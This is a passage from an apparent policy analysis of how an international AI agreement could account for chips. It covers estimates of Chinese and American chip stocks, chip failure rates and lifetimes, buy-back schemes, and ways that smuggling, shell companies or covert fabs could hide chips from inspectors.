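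The estimates overlap substantially but are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. The estimates also depend heavily on individual cases. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public.

### Counting rented chips

ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100e of compute, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about 14% of the world's total, compared with Epoch AI's 5%, mostly because the two figures include different things. Epoch AI's figure for Chinese owners plus its estimate of smuggled chips comes to about 1.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China is almost the same, but it adds about 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad.

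The number of rented chips is the least certain, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The delay in sending data over long distances seems unlikely to stop Chinese companies from using these chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk thinks it probably would. The chips in a training run mainly exchange data with each other, so their distance from the engineers matters little. In a breakout, the bigger problem for Beijing would be that an American owner could cut off access the same day.

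A second ChinaTalk writer, Nick Corvino, estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk says the two writers compared their work only after finishing. Their agreement makes the rough scale more believable, although ChinaTalk claims to be right only to within a factor of ten. The agreement is weak evidence about hidden stock, because an estimate based on known models would miss chips that are idle or used for secret projects.

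A reader's comment under the article cites a Chinese government speech that gave the country's AI compute as 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit operations, it would equal about 1.6 million H100e, close to the estimates for chips inside China. If it is for 8-bit operations, it would equal half as many.

### The H200s of 2026

These counts end before China's largest potential purchase of American AI chips. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for the H200 case by case, after years of denying them by default. It capped sales to China at half of sales to American users. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that this cap would allow just under 1 million H200s.

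Erich Grunewald, who worked on the CNAS estimate, expected China to acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, with a range of 150,000 to 600,000. If a B300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, like other Blackwell chips, 320,000 B300s equal 800,000 H100e. He expected legally imported H200s to make up about 60% of the total, or some 480,000 chips. Huawei would supply about 25%, and the rest would come from smuggling and from Huawei chips made illegally abroad.

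The H200s arrived much more slowly, mainly because Beijing held them back. By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but no chips had shipped (The Next Web, *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*). Nvidia had shipped the first ones by late August (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*).

In November, two unnamed people said that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, so deliveries to the mainland were probably in the tens of thousands, far below Grunewald's forecast. But if the chips in Hong Kong count as China's, the forecast was too low.

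Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with a stockpile that large. On 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, including the H200, to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. At $20,000 each, probably an underestimate, that would buy 120,000 chips, while a stockpile of 600,000 would cost $12 billion. Nvidia may not have booked all the stockpiled chips as sales, or the unnamed people may be wrong.

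Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* notes that Nvidia has not said whether the halt is permanent. Scarcity has made smuggling more profitable. CNA reports that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China by late October, three times the price a year earlier.

Chinese companies have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that export rules allow. Epoch AI's count covers only dedicated AI chips, so it would probably exclude them. Even if each card were only a tenth as fast as an H100, the cards would together equal more than 300,000 H100e.

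### Military and classified chips

Neither government publishes an inventory of the AI chips that its armed forces and intelligence agencies hold. For the US, sales figures set a loose upper limit. If an agency buys chips from Nvidia or AMD, the sale appears in the maker's revenue, so the chips are already included in the 20 million. Chips that an agency designed for itself would not be counted.

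The data do include one government machine, El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on American nuclear weapons. You et al. record about 44,500 AMD chips for it. Each chip is rated about as fast as an H100, so the machine has roughly 0.2% of the world's AI compute. Its size doesn't indicate how large classified systems are.

China's military holdings are harder to bound, because the figures for Huawei come from outside analysts rather than audited sales. Even legal imports are hard to track. Tang and Tran point out that buyers can redirect chips after import and use shell companies to hide their identity, and that China deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military technology. A military data centre could therefore be running chips that estimates assign to an internet company.

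### Who could trace what

The table combines figures from Epoch AI and ChinaTalk for the end of 2025 with the stockpile that CNA reported in November 2026. The figure for other owners is the 20 million total minus the other figures, so it is especially rough.

| Holder or source | H100e | What an inspector could start from |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | about 14.2 million | Company records; many very large sites, some abroad |
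| CoreWeave | about 850,000 | Company filings |
| xAI | about 550,000 | Two campuses near Memphis |
| Other owners outside China | about 2.6 million | Uneven records across many companies and countries |
| China: foreign chips bought legally | about 400,000 | Sellers' records of the buyer, though the chips may have moved |
| China: Huawei chips | about 700,000 | Records held in China |
| China: other domestic chips (not in the 20 million) | about 200,000 | Records held in China |
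| China: smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Court cases, news reports and whatever the buyers disclose |
| Chinese companies' rented chips abroad (already counted under their owners) | about 1 million (600,000 to 1.8 million) | The cloud companies' customer records |
| H200s in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000, unconfirmed | Warehouse and customs records |
| Military and classified chips | unknown | Whatever each government declares |

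The seven named American companies held about 15.6 million H100e, roughly eight times the amount inside China. Much of it is in conspicuous buildings. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about a million Trainium2 chips, and Epoch AI tracks its growth partly through satellite data. But Epoch AI's public map of such sites covers less than half of the world's AI compute, so inspectors would need the companies' own records for the rest.

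China's stock is much smaller, but American records cover only about a fifth of it. For Huawei's chips, inspectors would depend on Chinese records, which they could compare with factory output. The smuggled third of the stock would be harder to account for because the people who moved those chips deliberately left misleading paperwork.

The Chinese government could probably find a large share of these chips if it wanted to. Epoch AI notes that selling them is legal in China, and many may be running in ordinary commercial data centres. But declaring them would expose the buyers and suppliers to prosecution in the United States, so an honest Chinese declaration might require an American amnesty.

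China would also have reason to distrust the American inventory. If the seven companies left out 5% of their chips, the inventory would be missing about 780,000 H100 equivalents, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China.

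## How long ungoverned chips remain a threat

An AI chip has three lifetimes, which are often confused in arguments about how long old chips will matter. Its physical lifetime ends when it breaks. Its economic lifetime ends when running it is no longer profitable, usually because a newer chip would earn more from the same electricity. Its strategic lifetime ends when it no longer affects the balance between the parties to a deal. Engineers and accountants have figures for physical and economic lifetimes, though they argue about both. Strategic lifetime depends on how fast everyone else's chips and algorithms improve, and negotiators could unintentionally lengthen it.

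### How often chips fail

The most quoted failure rate for AI chips, 9% a year, is based on a 2024 report by Meta, which had trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days, faulty GPUs interrupted the training 148 times and faults in GPU memory another 72 times. Tom's Hardware calculated that faults at this rate would affect about 9% of the chips in a year. By December 2025, SpaceDaily was reporting the 9% as Meta's own finding.

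But Meta counted interruptions, and many interrupted chips work again after a restart. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites figures showing that a restart on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. Both figures include software and network failures, so they don't show how many GPU faults are permanent, but they make it likely that fewer than 9% of Meta's chips were dying each year.

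Meta's newer data support the same conclusion. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. GPU faults caused 31.7% of these interruptions. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about 3.3% of GPUs a year. Another category, faults in devices on the servers' internal connections, included some GPUs, and adding all of it would raise the figure to 5.2%. Even this figure counts some machines repeatedly. Meta traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers.

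Nvidia's recent chips also tolerate a good deal of damage. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,168 GPUs in Delta, an American research supercomputer. When a row of memory fails, these chips substitute a spare row. The A100 and H100 can also mark a bad memory address as unusable and keep running. Delta's engineers replaced GPUs that repeatedly ran out of spare rows, but an owner with no replacements might keep them for less demanding work.

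Some operators have had much worse results. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. Without repairs, those rates would remove 21–46% of a fleet in a year. The need for vendor repairs is a reason to expect hidden chips to fail faster than declared ones, because their owner could hardly send them back to Nvidia and would have to find another repairer or take parts from other broken machines.

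The longest record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that ran for nearly seven years. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) found that its GPUs were more reliable where they were better cooled. *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, a blog post by Goedecke based partly on that paper's charts, reports that more than 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled section survived three years. After six years, survival in that section ranged from over 90% in the coolest positions to over 60% in the hottest. Titan's chips were older and used less power than an H100, and technicians had to rework them three times, so these survival rates may not apply to H100s.

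Goedecke also traced the popular claim that AI chips last three years at most to an anonymous investor's post, which quoted an anonymous Google engineer whom a research firm had probably paid for an interview. He counters it with a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia began selling in 2020. An executive has a business incentive to say that, but the statement is still better evidence than the post. A loss of 3% to 9% a year seems a reasonable planning range for chips in normal use.

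Chips should fail more slowly in storage than in use. Heat and electric current cause much of the damage inside a working chip, and repeated warming and cooling strains the joints that hold it to its board. Storage avoids most of this damage, although damp can corrode a chip's contacts. The published failure data come from machines in use, so any rate for stored chips is a guess. If 1% of stored chips failed each year, 97% would still work after three years, compared with 75% at a failure rate of 9% a year.

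### Why a government may keep what a company scraps

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, an accounting practice called depreciation. Amazon lengthened its schedule for servers from three years to four in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). Before ChatGPT's release, the big cloud companies typically used a schedule of about six years (South China Morning Post). In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that two or three years was more realistic for AI chips, while Nvidia defended four to six.

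The argument over depreciation schedules was mostly about profits, and the schedules don't show when a chip will stop working. A company that depreciates a $25,000 chip over six years records a cost of about $4,200 a year. Over three years, the cost is about $8,300 a year, so a company that bought a million chips would report about $4 billion less profit each year.

Old chips lose value fastest where buyers can easily get new ones. When Nvidia launched its Blackwell chips, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there were "not many" circumstances in which the older Hopper chips were fine. But the price of the H200, a Hopper chip, tripled in mainland China in the year to October 2026. Rental companies still offer A100s, which are older than any Hopper.

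The usual reason for scrapping a working chip is that it takes up scarce electricity. Goedecke cites Nvidia's B100, which reportedly draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work. A company with a full data centre would therefore do better to scrap its A100s and use their power for B100s. A government that can't buy B100s doesn't have this reason to scrap its A100s.

Running old chips would not cost such a government much. An H100 draws 700 watts, so running it continuously for a year takes about 6,100 kilowatt-hours, or $610 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI counts an A100 as about 0.32 H100 equivalents and puts its power draw at 400 watts. Matching one H100 with A100s would cost about $1,100 a year in electricity, excluding cooling. The difference would matter to a cloud company competing on price, but probably would not deter a defence ministry.

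Failures used to be a better reason to retire old chips, because one broken GPU could stop an entire training run. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a conventional run on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and take 10 minutes to recover, leaving 44% of the time for useful work. Their method restarts only the affected group of chips while the rest continue, which raises the useful time to 80%. Kim and colleagues keep a standby copy of the training program on the same hardware, and tested this on up to 72 A100s. In their simulation of 131,072 GPUs, more than 95% of the time remained productive even with a recoverable failure every ten minutes. These methods were designed for new data centres, but they would also help anyone training a model on ageing chips.

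Epoch AI measured how long developers use a chip for their largest models, counting from the chip's release to the last model trained on it that was among the ten largest of its day. For five designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. By that standard, developers should soon stop using the H100, released in 2022, for their largest models. But the figure reflects the choices of companies that could buy better chips, and the H100s that trained a leading model in 2024 could still train the same model in 2028.

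### A shrinking share of the world's compute

The argument for waiting is that a fixed number of old chips becomes a tiny part of a fast-growing total. Suppose that a party hides H chips, measured in H100e, and adds no more. If they fail at a constant rate λ, then H·e^(−λt) of them still work after t years. Dividing by the world's total stock at that time, W(t), gives the hidden share:

hidden share = H·e^(−λt) / W(t)

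A loss of 9% a year corresponds to λ = 0.094, because e^(−0.094) = 0.91. If the world's stock W grows by a factor of g each year, W(t) = W(0)·g^t.

The table assumes that hidden chips start at 3% of the world stock, or 600,000 H100e out of 20 million. That share roughly matches Epoch AI's central estimate for the smuggled chips in China. It is a stand-in for the true hidden stock, because nobody knows how many of those chips Beijing would hide, or how many others it might. The table also assumes that 9% of the hidden chips are lost each year and that the world stock grows 2.5-fold a year. The last column adds the assumption that algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

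| Year | Hidden chips still working (H100e) | World stock (H100e) | Hidden share | Work the hidden chips can do, in H100e with year-0 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600,000 | 20 million | 3% | 600,000 |
| 1 | 546,000 | 50 million | 1.1% | 1.6 million |
| 2 | 497,000 | 125 million | 0.4% | 4.5 million |
| 3 | 452,000 | 312 million | 0.15% | 12.2 million |

After three years, the hidden chips' share is a twentieth of what it was. Nearly all of the decline comes from growth, which divides the share by almost 16, while failures reduce it by a quarter. If none of the hidden chips failed, their share would still fall to 0.19%. The dispute over whether chips last three years or eight therefore makes little difference to the share, as long as the rest of the world keeps buying chips.

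How quickly the hidden share shrinks depends heavily on how fast the total stock of computing power grows. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. The stock grew faster than that in 2025, when it tripled (Epoch AI), and three years of tripling would bring the hidden share down to 0.08%.

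Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects that compute growth will slow because the machines that make advanced chips are scarce. Measured by electrical power, growth would fall from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, and total compute would rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 by 2031. On that path, the hidden share would fall to 0.15% in about five years. The true share would probably be lower, since new chips do more work per watt. Three years of growth at the final rate of 1.25-fold would leave the hidden share at 1.2%.

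Running finished models depends on memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed, so counting in H100e may also understate how quickly old chips fall behind at this work. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. If that continued for three years, 600,000 hidden H100s that began with 3% of this capacity would end with about 0.02%. However, one year's growth is weak evidence of a trend, and hidden chips with a lot of memory would do better.

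### Better algorithms on the same chips

Meanwhile, the hidden chips can do more as algorithms improve. Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computation, or to get the same answers from a smaller model. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the same chip does 27 times as much useful work after three years. Allowing for the quarter of the chips that have failed, the hidden stock does about 20 times as much as when its owner hid it.

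The tripling is an assumption, and the true rate is hard to measure. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. That fall reflects cheaper chips and smaller profit margins as well as better algorithms. Some algorithmic improvements also won't work well on old hardware. The H100, for instance, lacks the circuits for 4-bit arithmetic that Nvidia added in Blackwell. But with 9% of chips failing each year, algorithms only have to improve by about 10% a year for the hidden stock to become more capable.

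The owner might not get all these improvements. Anyone can use published methods, but a secret project would have to steal or reinvent the ones that companies don't publish. A deal that limited large experiments might also slow the discovery of new methods. But the project's own scientists could make discoveries and keep them secret.

### Where waiting fails

Aarne and Petrie think a deal only needs to govern the moving frontier. Better algorithms usually help large training runs as well as small ones, so whoever has the most compute should stay ahead. That party could also use its better models to defend against the weaker ones. In the table, the hidden chips do 20 times as much work after three years, but everyone else's chips do over 400 times as much. If the danger is that one side will overtake the other, the threat from hidden chips shrinks considerably over time.

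The hidden chips' falling share of the world's compute helps much less if the danger lies in reaching a fixed level of capability. Suppose that training some dangerous model with today's algorithms takes 10 million H100s, running for as long as their owner can wait. The 600,000 hidden chips are far too few today, but as algorithms improve, they become enough after about 2.8 years, just as their share of the world's compute approaches its lowest point in the table. This result does not depend on how long the training run takes.

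Aarne and Petrie answer that the side with more compute can build better defences. This argument seems strongest for cyberattacks, because a government with 600 times as much compute could find and patch many software flaws before an attacker used them. It seems weaker for a model that helps design a pathogen, because the defender has to make and distribute vaccines, and extra compute helps with only part of that work.

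Rising efficiency also weakens any fixed limit in the deal. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s together without monitoring. If efficiency tripled every year, those 16 chips could do after three years what 432 do now. Aarne and Petrie propose that the parties review such limits and tighten them if small clusters prove more dangerous than expected. Each tightening would need another agreement between governments and would bring more existing chips under inspection.

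Waiting also works badly if the deal stops the world's stock of chips from growing, which some supporters might want. If the parties allowed only replacements for failed chips, the hidden share would fall from 3% to 2.3% in three years, and halving it would take more than seven. If they banned replacements as well, governed chips would wear out alongside the hidden ones and the share would not fall. It could even rise to 3.8% after three years if the hidden chips were in storage and failed at 1% a year while governed chips were in use and failed at 9%.

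A training cap would have much the same effect even if chip production continued. However many governed chips there were, nobody could use them for a training run larger than the cap. To pose a threat, the hidden chips would only have to be enough for a run above the cap, and their share of the world total would be a poor guide to whether they were.

All of this assumes that new chips are governed. Until they are, the ungoverned stock keeps growing. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a one-year delay would increase it from 20 million to 50 million H100e. Once new chips are governed, the same growth would shrink the ungoverned share of the world's compute. Three years later, the entire legacy stock, declared and hidden, would make up about 5% of the total, though undeclared production would slow that decline.

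### Buying chips back and destroying them

The parties could shorten the wait by buying old chips from their owners and destroying them in front of inspectors from both sides. At $25,000 each, the 15.6 million H100e that seven American companies held at the end of 2025 would cost $390 billion. That is close to the $400 billion the technology industry spent on chips and data centres that year, according to the South China Morning Post. But used chips should be much cheaper, and at a quarter of that price the total would be just under $100 billion. Many owners would probably accept new governed chips as part of the payment.

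A company's chips are cheapest to buy when it is about to replace them anyway, which is also when they are most likely to go missing. A company that retires 50,000 working GPUs would normally sell them, and the buyers might resell them in smaller lots until nobody could trace them. Goedecke notes that GPUs retired after years of cryptocurrency mining seem to work well enough. A deal could prevent this resale by making verified destruction the only lawful way to dispose of an old chip.

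The same rule would have to cover broken chips, as Aarne and Petrie propose for governed ones. Since a normal failure rate could be from about 3% to 9% a year, an owner could exaggerate its losses without attracting suspicion. On a stock of 15.6 million H100e, the difference between those rates is roughly 900,000 H100e a year, more than the whole hidden stock in the table. Inspectors should therefore accept a chip as dead only when they have it in their hands and its serial number matches the baseline declaration.

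Inspectors would also need to examine the chips before they were destroyed, because an owner could otherwise hand in cheap boards with copied serial numbers and keep the real ones. Some Nvidia models produce signed reports that could help confirm the identity of chips that still worked. For dead chips, inspectors could open a random sample and compare the silicon with the manufacturer's design. The facility would then have to crush both the processor and its memory, because a repairer could reuse either.

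A buy-back would do less about hidden chips. Private owners of smuggled GPUs might come forward if promised that they would not be prosecuted, but the price would have to be very good, since an H200 in a server cost over $110,000 in mainland China in October 2026. An open offer at that level would encourage smugglers to bring in more, so the parties would have to limit it to chips made before a certain date. A government keeping a secret stock would presumably not sell at any price.

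A buy-back that destroyed half of the hidden chips would lower their share of the world's stock as much as waiting eight months would, while that stock grows 2.5-fold a year. If the deal froze the total stock, the same destruction would equal more than seven years of waiting. If the danger threshold is fixed and algorithms triple in efficiency each year, destroying half of the hidden chips would delay their crossing it by about eight months, and destroying 90% would delay it by 2.3 years.

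## Whether either side could make chips in secret

Undeclared production could keep a hidden stock from shrinking to a tiny share of the world's compute. Suppose the hidden stock starts at 3% of the world total and factories divert 1% of their output to it. If the total grows from 20 million to 312 million H100e in three years, the diverted chips add up to about 2.9 million H100e, while only about 450,000 H100e of the original stock still work. The hidden share falls to about 1% instead of 0.15%, and stays near 1% for as long as the diversion lasts.

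A party to the deal could secretly obtain chips without governance mechanisms in four ways. It could build a secret chip factory, or fab. It could run an undeclared line at a fab inspectors know about, or overstate how many of that fab's chips were defective. It could order chips from a foreign manufacturer through front companies. Or it could stockpile unfinished processors and memory before the deal and assemble them afterwards. Smuggling finished chips is a different problem, because their maker has at least recorded producing them.

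Nobody has tested whether either side could make chips in secret under a treaty. But Huawei has already used front companies and a stockpile of parts to evade American export controls.

### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

A fab prints many copies of a processor on a disc of silicon, then cuts the disc into pieces called dies. US restrictions imposed in 2020 were meant to keep Huawei out of TSMC's advanced fabs. But Huawei ordered through shell companies, and TSMC made dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip and shipped them to China. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an early 2025 report from a Washington think tank, cites government officials who said that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei already had all of them.

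The case became public in October 2024, when the press reported that the Canadian research firm TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire dates the production to 2023 and 2024, so the orders could have gone unnoticed for between about ten months and nearly two years. The US Commerce Department took until 15 January 2025 to announce the Foundry Rule, which in effect restricts advanced chip manufacturing to approved customers.

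McGuire also gives a higher total of nearly 3 million dies. Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two 910B dies, so 2 million would be enough for a million chips. CSIS's industry sources said about 75% survived assembly, which leaves 750,000. Each performs about 60% as well as an H100 when running trained models, so together they would match about 450,000 H100s. Starting from 3 million dies gives 675,000. These chips probably make up much of the Huawei stock that Epoch AI counted, so they should not be added to it. McGuire thinks TSMC may have made the dies for nearly all of Huawei's 910B and 910C chips.

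More than a year after the discovery, published counts of the dies still differed by up to a million, which suggests that a hidden supply can be hard to measure even after it is found.

TSMC presumably had a record of every die it made. Inspectors who only compared its output with its records would have found nothing wrong, because the deception was about who the customer was. To detect it, they would have had to trace the dies to their final owner or open finished chips, as TechInsights did. TechInsights could do so because outsiders could obtain a Huawei processor. A government running a secret project would keep its chips in guarded buildings, so a similar scheme might last longer under a treaty unless inspectors also tracked the dies after they left the fab.

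Governments can also be slow to act on what they know. CSIS reports that American officials realised by December 2022 that Nvidia's modified A800 and H800 chips had undermined their export controls, but did not tighten the controls until October 2023. Breakout planning would have to allow for delays in both detection and response.

### What a concealed operation would need

Lithography machines project circuit patterns onto wafers. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that tracking critical equipment such as EUV machines could probably prevent covert chip production for years.

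A register of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines could plausibly expose secret production of the newest chips, but it is less likely to expose production of older designs. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has made 7-nanometre chips since July 2021 without EUV, using older deep ultraviolet machines that ASML also makes. (The number is the industry's name for a manufacturing generation, and smaller means newer.) CSIS's sources said in December 2024 that SMIC had enough of these older machines to make 85,000 advanced wafers a month. Nvidia's A100 was a 7-nanometre chip, so a register that covered only EUV machines would miss a secret fab making something like it.

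A fab also needs machines to etch the wafers, deposit thin layers of material on them and inspect the results. CSIS found that shortages of American tools of this kind had limited SMIC's 7-nanometre output more than lithography had. But a machine sold to a declared factory can end up in a different one. Two other Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, had bought such equipment after telling American suppliers that it was for less advanced chips. According to CSIS's sources, the equipment went to SMIC's 7-nanometre plant in a sale completed in early 2025, and Huawei's fab in Dongguan supplied more.

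Such machines need spare parts and expert servicing to keep running, which should give investigators more leads. But the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that gaps in servicing rules and checks after sale had let Chinese fabs maintain restricted tools. Foreign suppliers' records will also become less useful as China makes more of its own equipment. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that Chinese fabs have been told to buy half their chipmaking tools from domestic manufacturers.

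**Wafer processing** is very concentrated. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, the notes to a model treaty from If Anyone Builds It, puts TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at around 90%. Most AI chips use versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run. In early 2025, CSIS knew of only one active 7-nanometre line in China, at SMIC's SN2 plant in Shanghai.

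A secret fab could be smaller than SN2. CSIS estimates that a wafer holds about 80 Ascend dies, of which only 16, or 20%, worked fully at SMIC. With that yield and the same assembly losses, making the equivalent of 100,000 H100s a year would take about 2,300 wafers a month. SN2 was then processing about 20,000. But even a small fab needs a complete set of machines, and engineers improve yields partly through practice, so a small fab would improve slowly. At a yield of 10% instead of 20%, it would need twice as many wafers.

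Misreporting the yield of a known fab looks much easier than hiding a fab. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that SMIC's yield had reached 40%, while CSIS's sources insisted that it was still 20%. The newspaper's sources may have counted dies that worked at reduced performance. If informed outsiders can disagree by a factor of two, a fab with a 40% yield could report 20% and hide as many good dies as it declared.

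A party could also record partly working dies as scrap and keep them. Chip designs usually allow a manufacturer to switch off a faulty section and sell the rest as a slower product. Inspectors would therefore have to count the rejected dies and watch them being destroyed, as they would for old chips.

**High-bandwidth memory** (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Two or three companies make most of it, and there is good evidence that a shortage has held China back. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of memory. If each chip took two dies, about a million dies would be left over. The size of the shortage is uncertain, though, because SemiAnalysis's other estimate for that year was about 800,000.

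The memory shortage helps inspectors while it lasts, because a secret project would have to find memory somewhere. But it also leaves unused dies that could later be assembled into a stockpile of chips. An Ascend 910B die measures about 666 square millimetres, so a million would cover only about 670 square metres. Packed in trays, they would fit in an ordinary storeroom, and they would use no electricity until somebody assembled them.

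Huawei has stockpiled memory too. CSIS's industry sources said it had enough for at least a year of planned production, mostly bought from Samsung, possibly through shell companies. News of the American restrictions leaked in August 2024, so Huawei had four months to buy before they took effect in December. Treaty negotiations would probably last longer and give both sides the same opportunity. The baseline declaration should therefore cover dies and memory as well as finished chips.

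China's own memory industry could make the shortage temporary. CSIS judged in early 2025 that two domestic manufacturers, CXMT and XMC, had helped China make strategically significant progress on AI chips. If CXMT can make HBM in large quantities over the next few years, leftover dies will become usable chips, and foreign memory sales will be a much less reliable measure of Chinese output.

**Advanced packaging** joins the dies and memory into a finished chip. TSMC does much of this work for Nvidia. A secret packaging plant would need clean rooms and precise equipment, but not the lithography machines that print the processor. It would probably be the easiest of these factories to hide, and a party with a good stockpile of parts might need no other. A known packaging plant could also divert chips by exaggerating its losses. If it handled a million chips and reported a 25% loss when the true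 figure was 15%, it would have 100,000 undeclared chips.

Skilled staff are harder to hide than chip dies. Huawei has hired veterans of ASML, TSMC and the main American toolmakers for its equipment research centres in Shanghai and Shenzhen, which are trying to develop an alternative to ASML's EUV machines. Taylor Ogan, a Shenzhen investor quoted by CSIS, described thousands of people at the Shenzhen site, cut off from friends and family because the work was sensitive. He also said the new buildings were visible on Google Earth. Outsiders knew that the project existed and what it was for, but had little idea how close it was to a working machine.

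### Diverting chips from a larger output

The United States would have less reason to build a secret fab, because American companies already receive most of the world's AI chips. A government agency could have a friendly company order a few more chips than it declared, or buy them through a front company, as Huawei did. Chinese inspectors would have to check far more shipments to find the missing chips. Chip companies' audited accounts would help, since a large diversion would need a false explanation for the money. But a government could pay for the chips under another contract.

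Most of the factories are also outside the United States. Chinese inspectors would need access to TSMC's plants in Taiwan, memory factories in South Korea and probably ASML's customer records in the Netherlands. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) assumes that Washington and Beijing could instruct all the relevant companies, because those outside the two countries are in client states "kept on very short leashes". That seems optimistic. Taiwan in particular would hardly welcome resident inspectors from a government that claims the island, although it might accept inspectors from a neutral country.

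Suppose each side secretly diverted 1% of its output in 2026. Feith cites estimates of total output that year from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank: 6.89 million B300-equivalents for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. The American figure presumably includes chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan for American companies. The last column counts one B300 as 2.5 H100s. Nobody has shown that either side is diverting as much as 1%.

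| Producer | Estimated 2026 output (B300-equivalents) | 1% diverted (B300-equivalents) | 1% diverted (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6.89 million | 68,900 | about 172,000 |
| Huawei, high estimate | 160,000 | 1,600 | about 4,000 |
| Huawei, low estimate | 62,000 | 620 | about 1,600 |

Measured in computing power, a 1% American diversion is at least 43 times as large as a 1% diversion by Huawei. To match it, Huawei would have to hide 43% of its output if the high estimate of that output is right, and on the low estimate even its entire output would be too small. The gap looks much smaller in chip counts because Nvidia's chips are much faster. McGuire projects 6.75 million Nvidia chips and 1 to 2 million Huawei chips for 2026, so 1% would be 67,500 Nvidia chips and 10,000 to 20,000 Huawei chips.

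Allowing both sides the same percentage of unexplained losses would therefore heavily favour the United States. Giving both the same limit in H100e would be fairer but much harder to verify on the American side. If the limit were 4,000 H100e a year, inspectors would have to account for all but about one part in 4,300 of American output. No factory tracks its output that closely, so China would have to accept a larger margin or ask for something in return.

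China could gain a lot by cheating even though its own output is low. The TSMC dies could yield chips with the computing power of about 450,000 H100s, more than 100 times what Huawei would gain by diverting 1% of its own 2026 output on the high estimate. China's best opportunity may again be to have chips made in a foreign factory. CSIS warns that a chip designer approved under the Foundry Rule could act as an intermediary for Huawei, and that Huawei might try Samsung or Intel instead of TSMC.

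### Registers and inspectors

Aarne and Petrie propose registering chip factories and some of the machines inside them. Inspectors would visit factories at random to check that no line was making unregistered AI chips and that each registered machine was still on its registered line. SMIC has acquired tools from other companies, and a list of factories alone would not reveal that equipment had moved between them, so the machines need their own entries.

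Random visits can catch a long-running operation fairly reliably. Suppose a factory makes undeclared chips on 30 days a year, and inspectors always recognise the chips if they visit on one of those days. Twelve surprise visits a year would have a 64% chance of catching the factory (1 − (335/365)^12 ≈ 0.64), and 52 would have about a 99% chance. Inspectors should be able to recognise AI processors because, unlike smartphone chips, they have large connections for HBM and many circuits for matrix multiplication. But the visits have to be a surprise. CSIS cites an investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of missing servers onto others.

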